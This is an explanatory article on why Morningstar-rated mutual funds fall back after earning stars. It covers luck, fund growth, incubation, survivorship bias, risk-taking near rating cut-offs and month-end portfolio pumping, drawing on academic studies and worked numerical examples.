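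Studies also find that chance plays a large part in yearly returns. In Morningstar's *What Short-Term Fund Performance Tells Us About Future Returns*, active US funds had a roughly equal chance of landing in any quarter of their category the next year, whichever quarter they had started in. Morningstar's *Past Performance Is Still Not a Promise* tracked 1,212 European funds that were in the top fifth of their categories in 2022, and only 35 stayed there in each of the next three years. Chance alone would have left about ten, so there was some persistence, but in very few funds.

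Luck also explains why one-star funds tend to improve, which neither growth nor gaming explains. It could account for much of what Morey saw after a first five-star rating, too. Funds that have just done well are likely to own stocks that have just gone up, so they will tend to hold fewer momentum stocks later. The rating penalizes volatility, so it favours funds whose returns have been unusually steady for a few years, and their risk will tend to rise afterward.

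### Growth

A fund can also fall back because its success attracts money. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green set out this argument in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). A manager with good ideas can invest a small sum in the best of them. A larger fund has to buy more of each stock, which pushes up the price it pays, or turn to weaker ideas. In simplified form, the return investors can expect above an index is

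$$a - bq - f$$

where *a* is the manager's edge on the first dollar, *q* is the size of the fund, *b* is the cost of each extra unit of size and *f* is the fee. Suppose the edge is 3% a year, each $1 billion costs half a percentage point, and the fee is 1%. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion, when the expected advantage is zero. If a good year persuades them that the edge is really 3.5%, the fund grows to $5 billion and the advantage is zero again. The manager is skilled, but the fund company collects the benefit in fees, and past returns say nothing about future ones.

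Growth plausibly explains part of the fall that Morey found, since large inflows may make it hard to trade momentum stocks without moving their prices. But the model fits low-rated funds less well. It predicts that investors will leave a bad fund until it is small enough to match its index, and the persistence of poor results suggests that many don't leave soon enough.

Funds just above a star cut-off receive extra money, which allows a more direct test of whether growth lowers returns. Reuter and Zitzewitz found little evidence that it does. Morningstar's European study even found that larger funds, and those in greater demand, were more likely to stay near the top. That is only a correlation, since investors may be good at spotting funds that will keep doing well, but it doesn't support the idea that growth hurts performance.

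### Gaming, and how to recognize it

A fund company may also have earned the stars in ways that don't improve future returns. It might have started several funds and opened only the luckiest to the public, or moved a fund into a category with weaker rivals. The fund's later returns would then be ordinary, and it would lose its stars.

Luck, growth and gaming can thus all lead to disappointing results after a high rating. Even a steep fall doesn't prove gaming, because luck alone would produce a fall even if nobody knew about the rating. Better evidence comes from what managers and companies do, and whether their behavior depends on the details of the scoring rule.

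If fund managers trade differently when they are near a rating cut-off, that would be one sign that the star matters to them. A manager at the 11th percentile has more to gain from a small improvement than one at the 20th, because Morningstar always gives five stars to the top tenth of each category. Since that share is fixed, counting the funds on each side of the cut-off won't reveal the behaviour, and researchers have to look at choices such as how much risk a manager takes.

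A change in the rating formula can also show which behaviour depended on it. Before mid-2002, funds in the best-performing styles got the most stars and the most new money, which pushed up the prices of the stocks they held, according to *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability*. Morningstar then began ranking funds within each style, which spread the top ratings evenly across styles. Here investors were responding to the formula, but the same test works for managers. If they did something only because the old formula rewarded it, they should have stopped when the formula changed.

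Researchers can also test a placebo rule, a made-up cut-off or date that doesn't affect any fund's stars. If managers near the 15th percentile change their risk just as much as managers near the 10th, the fifth star is probably not the reason. A pattern that passes these tests shows that people are responding to the score. To call it gaming, a researcher must also rule out a benefit to investors, such as lower fees.

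## Which track records does the public get to see?

A fund company can improve the records it shows investors without managing any of its funds better. It can start several funds in private and open only those that do well, a practice known as incubation. Later it can close its disappointing funds or merge them into others. Investors comparing the funds on sale then see only the records of those the company chose to open and keep.

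### How companies incubate funds

As a doctoral student, Richard Evans noticed funds with fantastic returns that nobody could buy. He phoned one of the companies to ask why, and the company told him the funds were "incubating," a term he hadn't heard before, according to an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where he is now a finance professor.

*Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) describes how a fund company starts a number of funds with a small amount of its own or its employees' money. It runs them long enough to build a track record, then opens some to the public and shuts the rest. Until then the funds have no ticker, the short code investors use to look up a fund, and the company often doesn't report them to Morningstar or other data providers. When the company opens a fund, it gives the data providers the whole record, and they add months of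 past returns that outsiders couldn't see at the time.

In August 1995, for example, Putnam Investments owned all of the Putnam Research Fund and more than 80% of five other Putnam funds. Companies commonly put up the first money for a new fund, so Evans didn't count that alone as incubation. The Research Fund counted because Putnam also reported it late to the databases, and Putnam remained a principal shareholder until 1998.

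*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) is the main study and covers 1996 to 2005. Companies incubated almost a quarter of the new funds in that period. During incubation, these funds beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money than other funds when they opened to the public, but their performance advantage then disappeared.

The reversal matters to researchers as well as investors, because databases mix the private months with the public ones. Evans estimates that this mixing overstated funds' average risk-adjusted return by 0.84 percentage points, with every fund weighted equally. Leaving out very small funds didn't remove the bias, but two other filters did. One drops the early part of every fund's record, which also throws away good data from funds that were public from the start. The other drops only the months before a fund got its ticker, which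 wastes less data but requires knowing when each ticker was created.

In *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, Gibson and Finke (2014) used ticker dates to identify incubated funds among 1,698 active US stock funds. They counted 389 funds (23%) as incubated because they received their tickers at least 12 months after they started. These funds returned an average of 0.55% a month before opening and 0.37% afterward, while their average size rose from $18 million to $89 million. These are raw returns, so a change in the market could explain some of the fall.

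### The best of ten

"You take 10 funds, one is going to hit," Evans told the Darden School. That is slightly too strong. A fund without special skill has a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth of its category and a 90% chance of missing it. If a company starts N such funds and their results are independent, the chance that at least one lands in the top tenth is

$$P = 1 - 0.9^N$$

For ten funds this comes to 65%. The company will probably have a fund with a five-star record to sell, even though none of its managers is better than average.

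The size of the advantage can also be worked out. If the funds' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which would put a fund in about the top 6%. Suppose that luck gives three-year returns a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year. The best of ten then beats its category by an average of 4.6 points a year, and its expected advantage after opening is zero. (The arithmetic is the same for any set of private attempts, including versions of an AI model that a developer tests before publishing one score.)

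Funds from one company are rarely independent, since they may share analysts, research and favorite stocks. If every pair of funds has the same correlation, ρ, the average score of the best one becomes

$$E[\text{best}] = \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_N$$

where *m* is the figure for N independent funds. With a correlation of 1 the funds all get the same result, and picking the best gains nothing. The table shows how much a correlation of 0.5 reduces the benefit.

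| Funds started | Chance of a top-tenth record, independent funds | Average score of the best, independent funds | Chance of a top-tenth record, correlation 0.5 | Average score of the best, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.16 | 29% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.54 | 40% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.87 | 52% | 1.32 |

Going from ten funds to twenty adds much less to the best score than going from one to ten. A company can gain more by making its funds less alike. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that some companies run many funds with very different strategies so that one becomes a star by chance. *Mutual fund investors*, also from the University of Michigan, reports that the companies that do this usually have poor investment ability. A star fund brings money into the company's other funds as well as into itself.

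A company can also make each fund riskier. Doubling the spread of possible results doubles the average lead of the best fund, and the worst fund never reaches the public. The Darden School of Business article describes incubated funds as riskier and more concentrated for this reason. Gibson and Finke found that incubated funds with a few unusually large monthly gains before opening attracted more money afterward. MRAR deducts for volatility, but the deduction is often small compared with the differences in return, as the earlier examples showed.

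One privately owned firm incubated about a dozen funds, one of which showed a historical return of 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its results as a public fund were mediocre.

### Was it only luck?

Evans's 2009 paper has data on 55 funds that companies closed as well as 172 that they opened. To find the closed funds, Evans searched prospectuses and the semiannual reports that registered funds file with the SEC, looking for funds that had closed while the company was still a principal shareholder.

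The opened funds had returned an average of 1.31% a month during incubation and the closed ones 0.18%, a gap of more than 13 percentage points a year. After Evans adjusted for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The result held when he controlled for the fund's age, the size of the company and the popularity of the fund's type. So companies seem to have chosen which funds to open by raw return, the figure investors see first. A high raw return won't always produce a high star rating, because a fund gets no credit in its rating for rising with its whole category.

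The same companies judged their managers differently. Between 1995 and 2002, managers with higher risk-adjusted returns were more likely to move to bigger funds or get additional ones, but total return made no detectable difference. Evans concludes that companies choose managers for skill but choose which funds to sell based on what customers respond to.

Selection may not explain the whole advantage of incubated funds. If companies had started with an ordinary group of funds and opened the lucky ones, the whole group's average advantage over similar funds should be about zero. In Evans's data, the opened funds had beaten others with the same investment objective by 0.30 percentage points a month, and including the closed funds lowers the average only to 0.23. But returns varied so much that the 0.23 could be due to chance. Some failures are also probably missing from the data, because a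 fund that its company never registered would leave no filings.

But incubated funds may also have had help. Palmiter and Taha (2009) report in *Star Creation* that some companies subsidize funds in incubation and stop once the public has bought in. A tiny fund can also profit from opportunities too small to matter much to a large one, and its manager doesn't have to deal with customers moving money in and out. These advantages would raise the returns of all incubated funds, including the ones that later closed. Whether a fund's returns came from luck or a subsidy makes little difference to an investor, since neither continues after the fund opens.

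### Why companies also open funds that did badly

Fund companies release many incubated funds to the public even after poor results. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, studied 3,610 US stock funds between 1999 and September 2014. Of the 817 that companies had incubated, 354 (43%) had done worse during incubation than the average fund with the same objective.

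If companies had opened funds without looking at their records, about half would have been below average, so 43% suggests fairly mild selection. Incubated funds still beat others by up to 3.41% a year on average, close to Evans's figure, but a minority of very good records could have raised that average. Among the funds Evans could find, companies also opened about three times as many as they closed. The best-of-ten calculation therefore describes what a company can do, but the typical company was much less selective.

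Shirley and Stark found that companies tended to open weak funds when investors were putting a lot of money into funds of the same type. These weak funds also tended to have lower relative risk. A company earns fees on whatever it sells, so if customers want small-company funds this year, even a mediocre one may be worth opening.

Companies also opened funds with good records sooner and kept weak ones in incubation longer, which Shirley and Stark read as an attempt to sell good records before they faded. Choosing when to open can improve the record the public sees even if the company has only one fund. A fund whose manager has no skill has a 50% chance of being ahead of its category after one year. If the company can open it at the end of the first, second or third year, whenever its cumulative record is ahead, the chance of having a winning record to show rises to 69%.

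### What happens to the records of closed funds

Selection continues after a fund opens. When a company merges a weak fund into a healthier one, the weak fund's figures disappear from the listings. The Los Angeles Times (1993) warned that this modestly overstated the returns of stock funds as a group.

Companies have an ordinary business reason to close small funds, which earn little in fees. In data on US stock funds from 1995 to 2002, Evans found that size predicted closure better than returns did. A fund one standard deviation above average in size had about 30% of the average fund's risk of closing. Each standard deviation of higher total return over the past year was associated with a risk about a quarter to a third lower, while risk-adjusted return again made no detectable difference. The risk was highest for funds between three and five years old. Funds receive their first star ratings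 during that period, but a company might give any new fund a few years to attract customers, even without ratings.

Funds with poor returns are more likely to close, so the funds that remain have better records than the full group did. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) has the most complete early count. It covers all 2,071 known diversified US stock funds between January 1962 and December 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end, 417 through mergers and 258 through liquidation. The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year, and the liquidated funds had done worse than the merged ones.

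How much this distorts an average depends on the length of the sample. Counting only survivors overstated annual performance by 0.07% in one-year samples and by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. Part of the reason seems obvious, because more funds die in 15 years than in one. But Carhart and colleagues prove that the bias wouldn't grow at all if companies closed funds on the basis of a single bad year. In every year, the survivors' average would then be too high by the same amount,

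$$E[R \mid R > b] - \mu$$

where R is a fund's return, b is the return below which the company closes it, and μ is the average for all funds. The bias grows if companies look at several years together. Under a three-year rule, a fund's 1980 return counts in the company's decisions at the end of 1980, 1981 and 1982, so a bad 1980 has three chances to sink the fund. In a sample that ends in 1980 it has had only one. Longer samples contain more returns that have been through all three decisions.

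Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, instead followed all the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and used the merger terms to work out what investors in each merged fund received. This is closer to what happens to investors, whose money usually moves to another fund when theirs disappears. Their funds disappeared at a rate of 2.3% a year, compared with 3.6% in the larger study. Carhart and colleagues point out that following one group leaves out funds that started later.

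### Can missing funds create false persistence?

A test of whether good funds stay good can give the wrong answer if the data contain only surviving funds, even when every return is accurate. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that past winners in such data can appear to keep winning even when nobody has any skill. In their numerical examples, the effect was strong enough to account for the evidence of predictability that other researchers had reported.

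The effect depends on some funds being more volatile than others. Suppose that in each period, 100 wild funds gain or lose 10% with even odds, and 100 tame funds gain or lose 1% with the same odds. Companies close any fund that loses 10%. After two periods, all the tame funds are left, along with about 25 wild funds that gained 10% both times. The 75 survivors that gained in the first period (25 wild and 50 tame) gained an average of 3.3% in the second, while the 50 that lost in the first averaged zero. A researcher who saw only the surviving funds would conclude that winners repeat.

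In the real data, however, Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out the dead funds made performance look less persistent. This again seems to happen because companies judge funds over several years. A fund that starts badly survives only if it recovers, so the survivors that started badly all appear to improve. The surviving one-star international funds in Kinnel's study may have looked good for the same reason.

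### Adding the dead funds back can overcorrect

Researchers now usually include the returns of closed funds up to the month they closed. Juhani Linnainmaa, a finance professor, argued in 2013 that this can introduce an error in the other direction. According to Larocco (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*, the correction makes estimates of funds' alphas too low. Some funds close because they were unlucky, and after they close, later good luck can't offset their poor returns.

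In a small example that shows both errors, many funds have no skill, and each has even odds of beating or trailing its benchmark by 5% in any year. Companies close every fund that trails in its first year, so half the funds end with a one-year record of −5%. The rest run for a second year, and half of those finish with a two-year average of 5% and half with an average of zero. The true average is zero, but the average is 2.5% among survivors and −1.25% among all funds, including the closed ones.

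The second error comes from giving each fund's record equal weight, however short it is. Averaging all the funds open in each year, and then averaging the years, gives the correct answer in this example, which is zero. Carhart and colleagues calculated the average alpha both ways and got −0.14% a month from individual funds and −0.15% from the combined portfolio, so the reverse bias can't have been large for the average fund in their data. This bias matters more when someone uses individual records to estimate how many managers have skill, because some of the worst records belong to competent managers who had a bad start.

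The Investment Adviser Association (2021), an industry group, similarly objects that funds close for reasons other than poor management, so treating every closure as a failure understates managers' skill. As evidence, it cites the turnover among index funds, whose managers don't pick stocks. This is a fair point about skill, but less so about investors' experience, since they may have to find another fund whatever the reason for the closure.

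### How many funds survive today?

*US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026), a Morningstar study, has the best current figures. It counts the funds open at the start of a period and checks how many remain at the end. The table gives the results for periods ending in December 2025.

| Period | Active large-blend | Active large-value | Active large-growth | Index large-blend |
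|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62.4% | 61.1% | 63.3% | 80.4% |
| 15 years | 47.6% | 53.3% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| 20 years | 36.5% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 59.1% |

The 20-year figure for active large-blend funds implies that about 4.9% of funds disappeared each year, somewhat more than the 3.6% in Carhart and colleagues' data. A fifth of the index funds disappeared within ten years, which supports the Investment Adviser Association's argument, but the active funds closed at nearly twice that rate. Among active large-blend funds, 63% of the cheapest fifth survived the decade, compared with 51% of the most expensive fifth.

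Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026), which runs to June 2026, gives the lowest ten-year survival rate as 39%, for active funds that invest in small and mid-sized foreign companies. Weak funds still close more often than strong ones. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of US stock funds in the bottom quarter for performance merged or closed in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter.

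### How a closure can cost another fund a star

Closures make the average return of the remaining funds look better, but they make stars harder to get. In a category of 100 funds, ten get five stars. If the ten worst funds close, 90 remain and only nine get five stars. The tenth-best fund drops to four stars, even though its returns and those of the nine funds above it have not changed.

The same thing happens at the other cut-offs, and it affects more funds further down the ranking. The table uses simple percentages of the number of funds and ignores share classes.

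| Cut-off | Last rank above it, 100 funds | Last rank above it, 90 funds | Funds that lose a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Four stars | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| Three stars | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| Two stars | 90 | 81 | 9 |

Twenty of the 90 remaining funds lose a star and none gains one. So a company with two funds in a category doesn't raise the better one's rating by closing the worse one, and may even lower it by a star. Companies are therefore unlikely to close funds to raise their other funds' stars, but closing a fund does remove an embarrassing record from their list.

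Morningstar can rank a fund over ten years only against others that have lasted ten years. Of the 383 active large-blend funds open at the end of 2015, about 239 were left at the end of 2025. Five stars go to the top 10% of those survivors, which is about 24 funds, or 6% of the original group. If the closed funds were generally the weaker ones, a five-star ten-year record is harder to earn than "top 10%" suggests.

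Incubated funds lower other funds' ratings in a different way. If a company adds only its lucky funds to a category, they enter near the top, and each one that gets five stars takes a place another fund could have had. A fund that has been public from the start shows its whole record, but it competes with records chosen after the fact.

### Rules on records from before a fund opened

Before a US company can market a new fund, it has to register the fund with the SEC. Gibson and Finke, following Palmiter and Taha, distinguish private incubation, in which the company registers a fund only shortly before opening it, from public incubation, in which it registers the fund at the start but doesn't promote it until the results are known. SEC rules let a company market a fund on its returns from after registration, but not on those from before. The company doesn't have to tell investors how many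 other funds it started or what happened to them.

So a company that wants to advertise an incubated record has a reason to register early. Registration keeps the failed funds' returns in public filings, where Evans found them, but few investors are likely to search old filings for funds they have never heard of.

The SEC has acted in at least one case over what a company told investors about an incubated fund's returns. In 1999 it settled with Van Kampen Investment Advisory over an incubated growth fund that had gained about 62% in 1996. More than half of the gain came from newly listed companies whose shares had jumped as soon as they began trading. A few such shares can greatly raise the return of a tiny fund but would barely affect a large one. The SEC objected that Van Kampen hadn't disclosed this to investors, but it didn't treat incubation itself as an offense.

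Palmiter and Taha consider the practice misleading and want the SEC to require more disclosure or ban it. They also object that companies are allowed to advertise selected records from predecessor funds, similar funds and private accounts without explaining how they chose them. Evans thinks regulation isn't the best solution and would rather teach investors to use better measures. The two approaches could work together, because an investor can't apply the best-of-ten arithmetic without knowing that there were ten. Companies could easily add a line to the advertisement giving the number of funds they had started.

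Morningstar's 18-month cap on past results for model portfolios goes further than disclosure. The provider can still choose its luckiest model, but then has to wait for new returns, which nobody can select, before the model can be rated. In one of Morningstar's examples, a model entered the database on September 1, 2020. At the end of December 2021 it had 18 months of old returns and 16 months of new ones, two months short of the 36 needed for a rating.

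The cap weakens selection but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose again that a provider has ten independent models with no skill. If it could choose the best one using all 36 months of results, that model would have a 65% chance of ranking in the top tenth. If it chooses using 18 months and the other 18 come after the choice, the chance falls to about 40%, which is still four times that of an unselected model. A longer wait would reduce the chance further, to 10% after 36 new months, but then every honest newcomer would also go three years without a rating.

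Morningstar makes an exception for a model tied to a separately managed account (a portfolio that a firm runs for an individual client) if it already rates that account. The model can then use results going back to the account's start, presumably because the account's record was already open to inspection. In Morningstar's example, the model that was two months short would get three-, five- and ten-year ratings at once. For ordinary mutual funds, Morningstar's guide doesn't limit how many of the 36 months can come from before the fund opened to the public, so months in incubation seem to count in full.

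## How do managers change their trading near a rating cut-off?

A fund that has beaten 89% of its category is one percentage point short of a fifth star and the money it brings. Its manager therefore has much more to gain from a slightly better month than the manager of a fund that has beaten 80%. Ratings change often. In finance professor Sanghyun (Hugh) Kim's data from 1990 to 2018, about 14% of five-star share classes dropped to four stars in an average month, and more than 4% of four-star classes rose to five.

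A manager just short of another star can take more risk and hope for luck, or try to push up the fund's value on the last day of the month. The evidence on risk-taking is mixed, and most of it isn't about stars. Kim's evidence on month-end prices is specifically about stars, but the average effect is tiny.

### Taking more risk to catch up

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) describes an economic tournament as a contest in which the winner's prize is larger than everyone else's. Mutual funds fit this description because investors tend to put new money into the year's top performers but don't withdraw money from poor performers at the same rate. A manager who is behind at mid-year therefore has little to lose by taking more risk.

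The same reasoning works for a star cut-off. Suppose a fund is *g* percentage points above the cut-off (or below it, if *g* is negative), and luck in the remaining months will move it by an amount with standard deviation σ. If luck follows a bell curve, the chance of finishing above the cut-off is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For a fund two points short, doubling σ from 2 to 4 raises the chance of success from 16% to 31%. For a fund two points ahead, the same gamble lowers the chance from 84% to 69%. So managers just below a cut-off should want more risk, and managers just above it should want less.

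MRAR deducts for volatility, but the deduction is too small to prevent this. For ordinary returns, it is about 1.5 times the variance. Suppose a manager makes a few concentrated bets that raise a fund's yearly volatility from 17.5% to 20% for six months. The extra deduction lowers the fund's three-year result by about 0.2 percentage points a year, but the bets could easily move that result by more than 2 points a year in either direction. Sastry (2020) argues in *Shooting for the Stars* that MRAR is biased in favor of volatile funds.

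Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility in the second half by more than funds that were ahead, and the difference grew over the years. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how flows responded to performance between 1982 and 1992, and used this to work out which funds would gain from taking more risk late in the year and which from taking less. They then compared each fund's stock holdings in September and December, and found that the changes in risk were consistent with these incentives.

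Jeffrey Busse challenged the mid-year result in 2001. Six monthly returns give only a rough estimate of a fund's volatility, so Busse repeated the test with daily returns, and the difference between losers and winners disappeared. Busse traced the original result to a bias in the monthly figures caused by correlation between a fund's returns on neighboring days. This objection doesn't apply directly to Chevalier and Ellison, who looked at holdings.

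Later studies also disagree. *Compensation Incentives and Risk Taking Behavior*, a Federal Reserve paper on funds from 1976 to 1993, found that losing managers took extra risk early in the period but not later, the opposite of the trend Brown and his co-authors had reported. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that low performers took extra risk before 2000 but not after, and linked the decline to investors no longer directing money so heavily to top performers. *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, by Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, found no sign of a tournament among global and international funds.

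All of these studies look at behavior within a calendar year, but star ratings are updated every month. Del Guercio and Tkac found that investors respond no differently to a rating change in December than to one in any other month. There is little evidence on risk-taking near star cut-offs, though *Tilting at Windmills*, by Richard Evans, Kim and Thomas Maurer, finds that growth funds took extra risk before 2002, especially near the cut-offs.

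### What the extra risk costs investors

A manager might also change a fund's risk for good reasons, such as spotting an unusual opportunity. If so, the fund's investors should benefit. *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (Huang, Sialm and Zhang, 2011) tests whether they do.

They calculated how volatile a fund's current holdings would have been over the past 36 months and subtracted the volatility of the fund's actual returns over the same months:

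$$RS = \sigma_{\text{current holdings}} - \sigma_{\text{actual returns}}$$

A positive figure means the fund now holds a riskier portfolio than it used to. Both terms cover the same months, so a general rise in market volatility doesn't count as the manager's decision.

Their 2009 working paper covers 2,335 US stock funds between 1980 and 2006. The funds that had raised their yearly volatility most, by more than 2.5 percentage points, later trailed the returns predicted by a standard risk model by 2.6% a year, compared with 0.7% for funds with steady risk. That 1.9-point gap is several times the advantage Morningstar found for five-star over three-star funds.

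The funds that raised risk most were more likely than steady funds to have either a very good or a very bad year. Over the next twelve months, 15.2% of them finished in the top tenth and 17.7% in the bottom tenth, compared with 8.7% and 7.1% of steady funds. A fund company might accept those odds if it gains more from a top result than it loses from a bad one, even though its investors do worse on average.

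Funds with above-average fees, which earn more from each new dollar invested, were more likely to raise their risk and did especially badly afterward. Huang, Sialm and Zhang take this as a sign that fund companies were pursuing inflows. They also say that weak managers may be more inclined to change how much risk they take, in which case the extra risk partly reflects poor skill. The losses came mostly from concentrated bets on particular stocks or industries. They were worst among funds that traded little, so trading costs probably don't explain them.

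### How to lift a closing price

A mutual fund values its portfolio each day at the closing prices of the stocks it owns. If a manager buys more of those stocks in the last minutes of trading and pushes up their prices, the reported value of the fund's existing holdings rises too. This practice, called portfolio pumping, is illegal.

Suppose a $100 million fund holds $3 million of a small company's stock and buys more late in the day, raising the closing price by 2%. The fund's reported value rises by $60,000, or 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the price falls back the next morning, the gain disappears. The fund has overpaid for the shares it bought, and anyone who invested in the fund at that day's price has also overpaid.

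*Leaning for the Tape* (2002), by Mark Carhart, Ron Kaniel, David Musto and Adam Reed, made pumping widely known. It found that funds tended to beat the market at the end of a quarter, especially at the end of the year. *Do Mutual Fund Managers Care About Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2019) reports that on the last trading day of the year, the abnormal returns of indexes of similar funds ranged from 0.25% for large-company value funds to 1.74% for small-company growth funds. Small companies' stock prices are easier to move, so pumping should show up most in the funds that hold them.

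Saurin Patel and Sergei Sarkissian found more pumping among poor performers between 1992 and 2015. Earlier researchers had thought that top-performing funds pumped most, because they had the most new money to win. The newer finding is less surprising if managers are trying to cross a star cut-off, because there are cut-offs near the bottom of the ranking as well as near the top.

### Funds near a cut-off on the last day of the month

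Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, studied actively managed US stock funds from 1990 to 2018, with about 1.25 million monthly observations of their share classes. Kim estimated each class's rank at the close of the second-to-last trading day of every month, when the manager still had one day to change it, and measured the distance from that rank to the nearest cut-off. The test is whether that distance predicts the next day's return:

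$$R_{\text{last day}} = \beta D^2 + \gamma X + \theta + \varepsilon$$

R is the return above the S&P 500 index, in percent. D is the distance as a fraction, so ten percentile points is 0.10. X is a set of characteristics such as size and fees, and θ removes what all funds in a category had in common that month. If managers near a cut-off inflate their returns, β should be negative. Kim's estimate of β without X is −0.44, four standard errors from zero.

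The middle of the four-star band is 11.25 percentile points from the nearest cut-off, and the middle of the three-star band is 17.5 points away. At those distances, the equation implies that a fund right at a cut-off earned 0.56 basis points more on the last day than a fund in the middle of the four-star band, and 1.35 basis points more than one in the middle of the three-star band. For comparison, the average fund beat the S&P 500 by 7 basis points that day.

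The pattern reversed on the first trading day of the next month. The coefficient of 0.24 suggests that funds near a cut-off gave back about half of the extra gain. This estimate is less certain and statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

The effect was stronger where managers had more reason to pump or could do it more easily:

| Share classes compared | Extra last-day return at a cut-off, basis points |
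|---|---|
| All | 0.56–1.35 |
| Less than five years of returns | 1.0–2.5 |
| Small-company funds | 1.1–2.6 |
| Funds with a single manager | 0.7–1.6 |

Funds with less than five years of returns are rated on their latest three years alone, so one day's return counts for more in the rating. A manager who works alone has no colleague who might object. The effect was also more than six times as strong around the cut-off between four and five stars as around the others, which fits Reuter and Zitzewitz's finding that the fifth star attracts the most money.

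Young funds may also stand out because the measured distance from the cut-off is only approximate for older funds. Morningstar gives an older fund separate stars for each period and then averages the stars, but Kim averages the percentile ranks. This mismatch would make any real effect among older funds harder to detect.

### The placebo test

Funds near a cut-off might differ from others in ways that affect month-end returns but are unrelated to stars. Kim used the June 2002 rule change to check. Before that month Morningstar ranked all US stock funds together, and afterward it ranked them within the nine style-box categories. Kim instead ranked the funds by category before the change and all together after it, and also swapped the two periods' risk adjustments. This gave each fund a plausible rank that Morningstar wasn't using at the time.

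In 2000, a small-company value fund that had beaten 89% of all US stock funds would have been one percentage point short of a fifth star. Under the later rule, which ranked funds within their category, the same fund might have beaten 80% of small-value funds and been ten points short. Both ranks show that the fund had done well, but only the first was close enough to the cut-off to give its manager a reason to care about the last hour of trading in the month.

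Across the whole sample, the real and placebo ranks have a correlation of 0.76, but the real and placebo distances to a cut-off have a correlation of 0.10, because a modest change in rank can easily move a fund from the edge of a band to its middle. (Kim's introduction gives these correlations as above 0.8 and below 0.1.) When Kim put the placebo distances into the equation, the coefficient went from −0.44 to 0.01, and the next-day reversal also disappeared.

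The null result makes some rival explanations unlikely. If strong funds, or funds with a certain style, tended to do well at the end of the month, part of the effect should have appeared with the placebo ranking too. The result also suggests that managers have a good idea of where they stand before Morningstar publishes the ratings. But the placebo distances are so weakly related to the real ones that any effect linked to the real distances would vanish in this test, whatever its cause. So the test links the pattern to Morningstar's actual cut-offs but doesn't show what managers did.

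Kim ran a second placebo test on index funds, whose managers have little freedom to buy extra shares. Distance to a cut-off had no detectable effect on the funds' returns, though the estimate is probably too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

The 2019 version of the paper has more direct evidence. Kim found that stocks held mostly by funds near a cut-off rose more on the last day of the quarter, especially in the final 30 minutes of trading. The effect was stronger for stocks that are hard to trade without moving the price. Late buying would produce this pattern. However, the 2020 version leaves this test out of its main text. The test also covers only quarter-ends, where the 2020 version finds that the effect disappeared after 2002.

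### What changed after regulators took notice

The findings behind *Leaning for the Tape* began to circulate in 2000, and the SEC then started investigating suspicious month-end trades. Truong Duong and Felix Meschke later found that pumping fell substantially at quarter-ends and almost disappeared at year-ends between 2001 and 2011.

Kim split the sample at June 2002 to see whether managers had moved their trading to dates that attracted less attention. The table uses the coefficients from Kim's presentation slides, converted to basis points as before.

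| Last trading day of | January 1990–May 2002 | June 2002–December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| March, June, September or December | 3.1–7.5 | About zero |
| Any other month | 1.4–3.4 | 0.2–0.5 |

In the early period the effect was about twice as large at quarter-ends as in other months. In the later period it showed up only in the other months, and even there it had fallen by about 85%. Kim concludes that pumping for stars "largely migrated" to less prominent dates, but in that case the effect in those other months should have risen. The numbers better fit a simpler explanation, that pumping declined throughout the year and continued only in the months when regulators were less likely to look.

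SEC scrutiny may not be the only cause of the change. Morningstar changed its formula and comparison groups in the same month that divides the two periods, so the data can't separate the effect of scrutiny from that of Morningstar's changes. Some companies also seem to have found other methods. Pingle Wang found that after 2002, ordinary funds began pumping stocks held by the same company's star funds, which would make the trades harder to trace to the fund that benefited.

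### What can one basis point buy?

Raising a fund's return by one basis point on a single day raises its annualized three-year return by only a third of a basis point. Suppose a category has 300 funds whose annualized three-year returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Near the five-star cut-off, neighboring funds would be about 6 basis points a year apart on average. A manager would need to raise the fund's return by about 17 basis points on the last day to close that gap.

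Kim's estimates of the effect on ratings lead to a similar conclusion. A fund with a month-end spike one standard deviation (33 basis points) larger than usual was 0.77 percentage points more likely to gain a star, on top of a normal chance of about 7%. A spike of 1 basis point would raise the chance by about 0.02 percentage points, or one extra upgrade in several thousand fund-months.

The average may hide a few large cases, though. If one manager in 50 near a cut-off lifted the fund by 50 basis points and the other 49 did nothing, the average would be 1 basis point. Kim believes managers pump only occasionally, when the benefit is greatest. That seems plausible for an illegal practice, but averages can't show how many managers do it.

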